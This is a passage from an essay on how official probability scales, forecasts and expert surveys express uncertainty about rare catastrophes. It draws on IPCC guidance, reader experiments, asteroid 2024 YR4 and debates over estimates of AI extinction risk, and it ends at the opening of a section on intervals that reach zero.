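Official scales divide up the probability range in different ways. The IPCC's low classes all start at zero and are nested, so an event with a 0.5 per cent chance could correctly be called "exceptionally unlikely", "very unlikely" or "unlikely". EFSA uses much of the same vocabulary but gives each term a separate range. The UK yardstick has gaps between its classes, so it has no term for a chance of 7 per cent. On the US scale the classes touch, so 5 per cent is both "almost no chance" and "very unlikely".

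The IPCC's scale comes from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Work on the seventh report has begun, and *Background material* (2026), prepared for a February 2026 IPCC workshop but not endorsed by the IPCC, still cites the 2010 note as the basis for statements of confidence. The US scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Later amendments covered staff training and the official who hears complaints of biased analysis, not the scale.

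### Likelihood and confidence

Because a probability word does not show how good the evidence is, the IPCC rates confidence separately. Under the rules set out by Mastrandrea and colleagues, IPCC authors judge the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They combine these judgements into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula for combining them, so two teams could give different ratings to the same combination. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn against treating confidence as a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean an 80 per cent chance.

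Authors may add a likelihood word only when the evidence supports a number. A team assessing whether an ice sheet will collapse this century can write "very unlikely" if several independent models and the geological record all point to a chance below 10 per cent. If there are only two models and they contradict each other, the team should write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no likelihood. It can't write "about as likely as not" to mean that it doesn't know, because that phrase means a probability of 33 to 66 per cent.

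IPCC authors should normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and they then needn't state that confidence. A reader who knows these conventions should therefore be able to infer from a bare "very unlikely" in an IPCC report that the chance is at most about 10 per cent and that the evidence is good, but an uninformed reader will infer neither.

This rule stops authors from presenting ignorance as a forecast. But the worst outcomes often have the least evidence, so they are the most likely to appear without a probability. The note partly makes up for this by encouraging authors to describe the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, in numbers where possible and otherwise in words. It also suggests judging causes and effects separately. For example, authors may have little idea whether an ice sheet will collapse but be quite sure how far the sea would rise if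 it did.

IPCC authors have found it hard to keep likelihood and confidence separate. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, describes criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. The 2010 guidance note may have contributed to the confusion, because one paragraph implies that authors may combine a likelihood with a lower level of confidence if they state that level, while the detailed criteria call for high or very high confidence. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, propose using systematic reviews to support confidence ratings. This would make the ratings easier to check but would not change the number ranges assigned to the likelihood words.

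US intelligence analysts have to follow a stricter rule from ODNI, which bars them from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. In ODNI's usage, likelihood concerns the event and confidence concerns the basis for the judgement. An analyst can't write "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean that an attack almost certainly won't happen. The analyst has to call the attack unlikely in one sentence and rate the evidence in another.

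### Putting the number beside the word

These scales help only if readers know what the ranges are. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) describes an experiment in which Budescu and colleagues (2009) asked people to read sentences from IPCC reports and estimate the lowest, highest and best value for each probability word. One group saw only the words. Another could look at the IPCC's table at any time. A third saw the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". The third group came closest to the IPCC's meanings. Their ranges were narrower, and their typical answers shifted less towards 50 per cent.

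Budescu's team later extended the work to 24 countries, with more than 11,000 respondents, and again found that people understood the words better when the numbers appeared beside them. Data from that survey also show that a table elsewhere on the page helps little. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, looked at British and Australian participants who could consult the IPCC's table as they read. Only 27 per cent of the British best estimates and 25 per cent of the Australian ones fell inside the official ranges.

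The ranges are probably part of the problem, because official scales define the same words differently. Taking "very unlikely" to mean 15 per cent is consistent with the US intelligence scale but not with the IPCC's.

### Scales built from ordinary usage

If people don't use words as the official scales define them, an organisation could change its scale to match how people use them. Ho and colleagues tried this with about 340 US participants for each of four phrases. For each participant and phrase, they drew a triangle that rose from zero at the person's lowest estimate, peaked at the best estimate and fell back to zero at the highest. They averaged the triangles for each phrase and put the boundary between neighbouring phrases where the average curves crossed. The resulting ranges were 0 to 15 per cent for "very unlikely", 15 to 40 for "unlikely", 40 to 75 for "likely" and 75 to 100 for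 "very likely". They also built a simpler version from the best estimates alone.

The researchers then checked both versions against the British and Australian answers. Roughly 40 to 50 per cent of best estimates fell inside the new ranges, depending on the country and the method. (The paper's text and its table give slightly different averages.) That is a clear improvement on 25 to 27 per cent, but about half the estimates still fell outside, and some of the gain comes from widening the ranges for "very unlikely" and "very likely". "Likely" now starts at 40 per cent, so a writer could use it for something that will probably not happen. This may be because the study had no middle phrase, which left four phrases to cover the whole scale.

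In a second study, Ho and colleagues had 34 Canadian intelligence analysts rate how well each of eleven probabilities, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, could replace each phrase. They built a scale from these ratings and tested it on 27 UK analysts. On average, 79 per cent of the UK analysts' judgements fell inside the new scale's ranges, compared with 53 per cent for the US scale and 56 per cent for an older UK Defence Intelligence scale.

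Much of the advantage over the US scale comes from the two extreme phrases, "remote chance" and "almost certain". According to the supplement by Ho and colleagues, no UK analyst's reading of "remote chance" fell within the US range of 1 to 5 per cent, and only 12 per cent of readings of "almost certain" fell within 95 to 99. The analysts chose from a grid with no options between 0 and 10 or between 90 and 100, so they had almost no way to match the US ranges. When the researchers dropped the two phrases, the US scale scored 81 per cent and the best new scale 79. The study therefore gives little reason to prefer a scale built from usage for the middle of the range, and its grid was too coarse to settle the question for the low end, which matters most for catastrophes.

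### Words, numbers or both

Ho and colleagues recommend combining words with numbers when the evidence is too weak for numbers alone. Mandel, a co-author of that paper, later doubted that the words add anything. He and Irwin showed 1,202 people in the US and Canada NATO's intelligence scale, on which "unlikely" means 10 to 40 per cent and "likely" means 60 to 90 per cent. Some participants saw the scale without the numbers. They all then read an analyst's forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or, in another version, die. The forecast contained a word, its range, or both, and participants estimated the probability the analyst meant.

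| Format of the forecast | Best estimate inside NATO's range | Average share of reader's range inside NATO's |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 40% |
| Word and range | 69% | 72% |
| Range only | 69% | 75% |

The figures in the table cover only people who had seen the full NATO scale. Adding the range to the word made a large difference, but showing the range without the word worked just as well. Among people who saw only words, the median answers for "unlikely" and "likely" were both about 50 per cent, so a typical reader hardly distinguished between opposite forecasts. About 37 per cent of them answered within a point of 50, compared with 9 per cent of those who saw the word and range and 6 per cent of those who saw only the range. The question about "half of these civilians" may have nudged some people towards 50, but it had much less effect on those who saw a range.

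Failure to recheck the NATO table doesn't fully explain the poor result for words. Participants could look at the table again before answering, and those in the word-only group who did so gave better answers, but they still did worse than people who had the range in the sentence. About 11 per cent of the word-only group gave 50 per cent as their lowest, highest and best estimate. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people don't translate probability words into numbers at all.

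Even in the range-only group, where participants could see the range on the screen while they answered, nearly a third gave a best estimate outside it. Some were presumably not paying attention, and others may have given their own opinion of the civilians' chances. Repeating a range is also an easy test of understanding, and the experiment does not show that people who see "10% to 40%" make better decisions.

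Still, this evidence makes it hard to defend a separate table as the main way to tell readers what a word means. A writer who keeps the words should print the range in the same sentence, though the word could probably be dropped without losing accuracy. Readers may then mistake the range, which only defines the word, for the assessor's own uncertainty. An analyst who is sure that the chance is close to 12 per cent should write "about 12 per cent", not "unlikely (10–40%)".

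### Chances below 1 per cent

The experiments mostly used mid-range probabilities, whereas many estimates of catastrophe are far below 1 per cent. The IPCC's lowest class, "exceptionally unlikely", runs from 0 to 1 per cent, so it covers both a 0.9 per cent chance and a one-in-a-billion chance. For a disaster that would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, the first amounts to 72 million expected deaths and the second to eight.

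EFSA's lowest class has the same limits but a worse label, "almost impossible". Few people would accept that description of a nuclear accident with a 0.9 per cent chance. The UK's "remote chance" covers a wider range, from 0 to 5 per cent. The US scale is the only one of the four with no word for chances below 1 per cent. An analyst who thinks that an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance has to give a number or else write "almost no chance", which officially means at least 1 per cent, ten times the analyst's estimate. Ho and colleagues point out that these neglected extremes can matter a great deal to people who read intelligence reports.

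The IPCC, UK and EFSA scales avoid that gap by starting at zero, which leaves open whether their lowest terms include impossible events. Those terms give only an upper limit on the probability. That may be enough for a statement about rainfall, where anything under 1 per cent is usually safe to ignore, but the point of assessing a catastrophe is often to find out how far under 1 per cent its probability is.

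An organisation could add more words, one for each factor of ten. European medicine leaflets similarly use "rare" for side effects that affect between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people and "very rare" for anything less common. But Ho and colleagues note that, according to research on the European guideline, people understood its words differently from how it defines them. In their own study, Canadian analysts barely distinguished "remote chance" from "very unlikely", which are separate classes on the US scale. If professionals barely distinguish those two, using five or six phrases for probabilities below 1 per cent seems hopeless without numbers attached.

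Readers also take the lowest terms to mean much higher probabilities than the official scale assigns them. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) had 149 people in the UK play a lottery that described the chance of winning £2 with an IPCC phrase, without showing them the IPCC's table. When asked afterwards what "exceptionally unlikely" meant, participants gave a median answer of 5 per cent and an average of 10, with answers ranging from 0 to 95. The median is five times the IPCC's upper limit of 1 per cent for that phrase.

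Giving people a number, however, did not make them value the lottery more sensibly. The researchers asked participants for the lowest price at which they would sell their ticket. A 1 per cent chance of £2 is worth 2 pence on average, but people who knew that the chance was 1 per cent wanted about 75 pence, and people who saw "exceptionally unlikely" wanted about 76. The design may have encouraged these high prices, because participants picked from an urn of ten tickets, and anyone who imagined a single winning ticket among the ten would have thought the chance was 10 per cent. Even so, the result suggests that stating "1 per cent" on its own may do little to help people value a small chance.

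### The Torino scale and asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers have used the Torino scale since 1999 to classify the danger from asteroids. It gives each object a whole number from 0 to 10, based on the probability of a collision and its energy. Level 0 means that the chance is effectively zero or that the object is too small to matter. Level 3 means at least a 1 per cent chance of a collision that could cause local destruction, and level 4 means the same chance of one that could devastate a region. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen, with 10 for a global catastrophe.

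The probability needed to move an asteroid from level 0 to level 1 falls as its energy rises, so a probability that astronomers would dismiss for a small rock can still count for a large one. With a phrase such as "very unlikely", readers have to adjust for energy themselves. The disadvantage of combining probability and energy is that a single level covers many different probabilities, and the case of asteroid 2024 YR4 shows why astronomers also publish the percentage.

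Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was probably between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to destroy a city, and it had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA and the European Space Agency published updated estimates of that chance as new observations came in. In late January 2025 it passed 1 per cent, which put the asteroid at level 3 on the Torino scale and led the International Asteroid Warning Network to issue a formal notice. NASA's estimate rose to 2.3 per cent on 7 February and 3.1 per cent on 18 February, the highest ever for an object of that size. The European estimate peaked at 2.8 per cent. NASA then cut its estimate to 1.5 per cent on 19 February, 0.28 per cent on 20 February and 0.004 per cent on 24 February, by which time the asteroid was back at level 0.

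One would expect such a rise in the weeks before astronomers rule out a collision. To simplify, suppose they know only that the asteroid will cross a line one million kilometres long and that the Earth, almost 13,000 kilometres wide, lies somewhere on it. If every point on the line is equally likely, the chance of a hit is about 1.3 per cent. Better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.2 per cent, even though the astronomers now know more and the asteroid's path hasn't changed. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. According to the official description of level 3, new observations will most likely return the object to level 0.

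The asteroid stayed at level 3 while NASA's estimate tripled and then began to fall, so a reader who followed only the level would have missed both changes. The UK yardstick's words would have been even less informative, because "remote chance" was the right phrase on both 18 and 24 February, although NASA's estimate fell by a factor of 775 between those dates.

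## Whether a number is justified when there is no record of past cases

NASA could sharply revise its estimate for asteroid 2024 YR4 because it had a tested theory of orbits and kept receiving new observations. People who forecast whether AI will wipe out humanity also give their answers as percentages, but they have no tested theory to work from and no earlier extinctions of that kind to count.

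In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on these figures. They reissued the essay in October 2026 with a new preface, complaining that "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI will destroy humanity, was influencing policy more than ever, although the estimates were no more rigorous than in 2024. They object to governments using extinction forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on the open release of AI models. They don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and Narayanan advises a panel that forecasts AI progress.

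### Past cases, theories and track records

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a legitimate state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials who act on a probability must be able to explain where it came from. They accept only three kinds of explanation (past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's track record) and argue that none is available for human extinction caused by AI.

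An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident by counting accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. The choice of class might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which an insurer can accept. For human extinction from AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think these are no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, though they accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree.

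Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies that many serious risks lack a clear reference class. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, but governments still have to judge whether another might. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, also describes its question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The combined forecast rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Over the same period, some commentators wrote that Russia would not invade, and President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". The number was more useful than the phrase, but the forecasters had evidence of troop movements, and the outcome was known within eleven weeks.

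A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the brain, but that assumption is far shakier than the physics of asteroids and is irrelevant to loss of control.

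Small AI disasters might help us estimate the risk of large ones, as small asteroids do for large asteroids. Harford, writing in the *Financial Times* in September 2026, suggests that we might learn something about larger losses of money or life from smaller ones. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts that this would work for extinction, because there have been too few AI deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would describe today's technology rather than the future systems people worry about. That objection seems right for extinction, but it is weaker for a cyberattack that costs $100 billion, because there are plenty of smaller attacks to learn from.

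Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can offer only past successes as a reason to be trusted. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar reports that 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records on shorter-term questions, took part. They spent months forecasting and trying to persuade one another. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI experts still disagreed widely about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median estimate was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent.

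Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle this disagreement. To show why, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it. The other does too, except that he reports 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower, even for a one-in-a-million event. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster will have the better score, one would need about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic rule, which scores the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which averages squared errors.

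These figures depend heavily on the set-up. The two forecasters differ on only 1 per cent of questions, and luck on the rest outweighs the difference. If both answer the same questions, that luck cancels out. If the questions also cover only events with true probabilities spread evenly below 1 per cent, roughly a thousand are enough under either rule. A cruder test needs fewer questions. If someone gives 1 per cent to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, that person has probably been overestimating, because the chance of that result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent, if 1 per cent were right.

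The essay therefore goes too far in saying that nobody can detect systematic exaggeration of rare risks. For AI extinction, though, there aren't 300 comparable events to check, so the point about track records depends on the lack of a reference class.

Hickman suggests checking forecasters on short-term questions about AI instead. Someone who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserves less trust when they call it all hype. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of milestones, provided that the questions are unambiguous. But a forecaster who predicts next year's test scores well has only shown skill at judging how fast AI will improve. The risk also depends on whether a far more capable system would turn on people and whether anyone could stop it, and test scores provide little evidence about either.

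### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who forecasts 0 per cent for an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range.

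They partly undercut this last point in a footnote, where they say that the rule rewards reporting the average. An average can lie well above most of the values it summarises, as it did for the engineer whose worst case supplied more than half of the total. This is not a distortion if the forecaster's weights are sensible, but someone who reports 3 per cent may think the risk is probably below 1 per cent.

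The essay sets aside reasons why forecasters might *under*estimate the risk, because it holds that the burden of evidence lies with those who want to restrict freedom. One reader commented that uncertainty means the risk could be higher as well as lower. The essay also makes a probability judgement without a number when it claims that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. Placing the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions may be a sound principle of liberal politics, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. Someone who thinks AI developers are imposing a danger on everybody else would place the burden on the developers.

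### How much accuracy rounding destroys

Critics often complain that the finer digits of numbers based on judgement are noise. If so, rounding the numbers to a few broad classes should do no harm, and might even help by making overconfident forecasts less extreme. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this on 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that US intelligence sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The forecasters, 1,832 volunteers, answered 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. The sponsors did not try to choose questions that suited statistical models.

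The researchers moved each forecast to the middle of its class and calculated how much worse its Brier score became. With three equal classes, for example, a forecast of 90 per cent becomes 83.3 per cent. The table gives the average increase in error.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The official US intelligence scale | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal classes | 1.9% | 40.4% |
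| Three equal classes | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two equal classes | 31.4% | 562.0% |

Rounding increased the best forecasters' errors by the largest percentages, partly because those errors were so small to begin with. If a superforecaster gives 1 per cent to an event that doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 7 per cent, the middle of the lowest of seven equal classes, raises the error to about 0.005, which is about fifty times larger but still small. The median increases were smaller, at 10.2 per cent for the seven classes and 1.7 per cent for the official scale.

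For most people, the official scale's seven classes lost very little, and Friedman and colleagues have a much stronger case against using only two or three classes. But their method assumes that everyone who reads "unlikely" takes it to mean the exact middle of the official range. Real readers are far less accurate, so replacing a number with a word presumably loses more than the table suggests.

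The ability to make fine distinctions did not depend on education or numeracy once the researchers took overall accuracy into account. It was associated with practice, teamwork and a one-hour training session. An organisation could probably train analysts who say they are not good with numbers.

Friedman said that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, according to a US Holocaust Memorial Museum account of what appears to be an earlier version of the study. The published results support this only for superforecasters. In the lowest of the seven equal classes, from 0 to 14 per cent, rounding made superforecasters' median Brier score 32 per cent worse but made the median score for forecasters as a whole slightly better. The improvement suggests that many forecasters were too confident when they gave very low numbers.

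Even the superforecasters' result concerns differences such as 1 per cent against 7, so it provides no evidence that anyone can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. The Brier score could hardly detect such a skill, because when the event doesn't happen, the two forecasts' scores differ by about a millionth of a point. Under the logarithmic rule, the researchers had to replace every forecast of 0 with 1 per cent to avoid infinite penalties, which erased any finer distinction at that end. The questions also closed an average of 76 days after each forecast. The study shows that numbers based on judgement can contain real information about a complicated world, which is enough to refute a blanket objection to them, but it doesn't show that a forecast such as "0.3 per cent by 2030" is reliable.

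### The forecasts of 2026

That figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts, who answered questions for the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* between 19 May and 10 June 2026. They considered a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end.

In September the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading AI models a similar question and published the median of their answers in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). It justifies this by pointing out that an AI model had matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July.

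A third set comes from 272 specialists in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons in between. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked them about 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

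The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was greater than 10 per cent. Harford quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, as telling the BBC that 10 per cent was "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

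| Forecaster | Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% (medians) |
| Four AI models (same institute) | AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% (medians) |
| Delphi study (Saeri and colleagues) | One kind of AI risk causes over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | 12.8% to 21.5% for the five risks rated most severe (means) |
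| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | about 2036 | over 10% |
| Hinton | "Doom", as quoted | no date quoted | about 10% |

The largest gap for 2030, between 0.3 and 21.5 per cent, comes mostly from the definition of the event. In the Delphi study, a loss of $100 billion is enough for a "catastrophe". Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The institute's panel also estimated the chance of a lesser event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and its median was 62 per cent. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough estimate of about 15 per cent, which is in the same region as the Delphi figures.

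The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reported to the public at least a 10 per cent chance of over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. This is a fair summary, but many readers will remember the million deaths rather than the financial losses, which are probably the easiest threshold to reach.

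Other features of the Delphi study push its numbers up. Its main scenario assumes that nobody takes further measures against AI risks. With "pragmatic" measures, the highest figures fall to about 12 per cent. The study reports means, which a few very worried people can raise, while the institute reports medians. Saeri and colleagues add that their experts are not proven forecasters, and that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who don't.

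The difference between catastrophe and extinction is just as important. The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 per cent and the chance of extinction by then at 0.0001 per cent, which is 100 times lower.

The estimates also depend on assumptions about AI progress. The institute's experts put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 per cent if AI remains a capable assistant, and at 1 per cent if it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by then.

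Some disagreements remain after all this. Hubinger gives a probability of more than 10 per cent, while the panel gives 2 per cent, or 5 per cent if AI advances rapidly. His event is worse than the panel's and his deadline is earlier than 2050, so a consistent forecaster would give his event the lower probability. "More than 10" has no upper limit, so the gap may be even larger. The AI models' and human experts' estimates for 2050 also differ by a factor of three, although they concern nearly the same event. Hinton's remark, at least as quoted, is not specific enough to compare with the other estimates.

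Medians hide much of the disagreement between experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation came from differences between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. An interval showing only the range of the experts' best guesses would therefore leave out much of the uncertainty.

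The Delphi study gives intervals, such as 16.9 to 26.4 per cent around the mean of 21.5 for dangerous AI capabilities. This is a 95 per cent confidence interval for the panel's mean, not the spread of the experts' estimates, and it would shrink if more people of the same kind took part, however much they disagreed. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, so an interval of this width implies that individual estimates had a standard deviation of about 14 to 31 percentage points. Saeri and colleagues say that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

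The four AI models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 per cent (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5 per cent (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The models were presumably trained on many of the same published forecasts, so any agreement among them is weak evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2024 that later forecasters could anchor on the tournament's medians, adjust them slightly and appear to confirm them.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

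In some fields experts have a theory and can calculate the risk of a catastrophe, sometimes with a tiny result. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a result is only the probability of disaster *if the argument behind it is sound*. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. Then:

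(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001001.

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second part, so lowering the report's figure would hardly reduce it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist, Michelangelo Mangano, speaking of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk on the safety of particle colliders. Replacing one in a billion with a probability that small would still leave a risk of one in a million.

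The chance of a flaw can at least be estimated from evidence. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 1 in 16,000 papers, and one statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, but a safety report on a collider presumably gets more checking than the average medical paper.

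Ord and colleagues also discuss the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the US. Before it opened, physicists calculated that the yearly chance of creating a form of matter that could consume the Earth was below two in a billion. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. It relied partly on the Earth's long survival, but observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is.

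After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original limit. So an argument can have a serious flaw and still reach a correct conclusion. This case suggests that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is too favorable to the physicists, but it doesn't support a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if there is a flaw. Ord and colleagues admit that the second number is the hardest to estimate.

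When a calculated risk is below one in a billion, nearly any flaw that matters will mean the true risk is higher, because there is almost no room for it to be lower. With a calculated risk of 30 per cent, it could just as well be lower. Ord and colleagues say their argument does not forbid everything that can't be proved safe. They argue that although nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's.

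The remedy is to add independent arguments. A later study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes argued that they would evaporate, that stable ones would be unlikely to lose their electric charge as a dangerous scenario requires, and that if both points were wrong, black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars. If each argument had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. They share some physics, so the real figure is probably higher, but still much lower than the risk of relying on one argument.

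This reasoning makes little difference to estimates that are already moderate. In Ord and colleagues' example, allowing for a flaw raises a risk from 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent, so it can't change Hubinger's figure much. It can have a much larger effect on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.0001 per cent for extinction by 2030. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that their picture of AI is badly wrong, and a 1 in 100 risk of extinction if it is, the risk is about 0.01 per cent, a hundred times their estimate. They may have allowed for this already.

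### Words or wider intervals

Ord and colleagues' correction rests on guesses. Changing both of the 1 in 1,000 figures to 1 in 10,000 would make the answer about 1 in 100 million, while changing both to 1 in 100 would make it 1 in 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, so any forecast that allows for this must be partly a guess.

An honest assessor could therefore report a range from one in a hundred million to one in ten thousand. The upper end is ten thousand times the lower end, so readers can see that the calculation has settled much less than "one in a billion" implied. "Extremely unlikely" would be true of every value in the range, but it wouldn't show readers how uncertain the estimate is.

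If the evidence for a forecast based on judgement alone is too thin for "2 per cent", it is also too thin for "very unlikely", because that phrase also means that the probability is low. Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should choose policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and "negligible" needs a threshold too. Only Kent's "possible", used without a modifier, implies nothing about the odds, and it won't help a government decide what to do first.

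Using numbers can also make mistakes visible, as an example in Hickman's own essay shows. Someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which they think has a 1 per cent chance of happening. These beliefs are inconsistent, because the cyberattack scenario alone contributes 1 per cent of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's stated total. If they had said only "almost no chance" and "rather more worried", nobody could have spotted the error.

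Giving a number does not ensure that readers understand it. Lina Khan, when chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her outlook as optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent, which Narayanan and Kapoor report left experts bewildered. Narayanan and Kapoor describe forecasters turning vague fears into exact-looking figures, which officials then turn back into vague fears. This is a fair complaint about a lone percentage. An interval reduces the false exactness, and a sentence on how the forecaster arrived at it ("this is a judgement, with no model behind it") would address most of the remaining problem. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence.

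A distribution is better still if the forecaster can supply one. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent, but he prefers to present a spread of possible risks because averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. On his figures, the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. Presenting the spread lets critics see which assumptions to attack, though it does not improve the evidence behind the inputs, and the spread could be badly wrong too.

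A drawback of wider intervals is that a range such as 0.01 to 10 per cent may not settle a decision. For such cases, Narayanan and Kapoor advise adopting policies that make sense across a range of possible risks. The reader who objected that uncertainty cuts both ways added that those policies should also work if the risk is high, and Hickman asked what range Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. A government needs to know that range to follow the advice, and the word "unlikely" doesn't specify it.

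## Whether an interval that reaches zero means no risk

Many published intervals for catastrophic risks start at zero. A critic can argue that because the range includes zero, there may be no risk, and so nobody has shown that there is one. Critics who argue this usually conclude that nobody needs to do anything yet.

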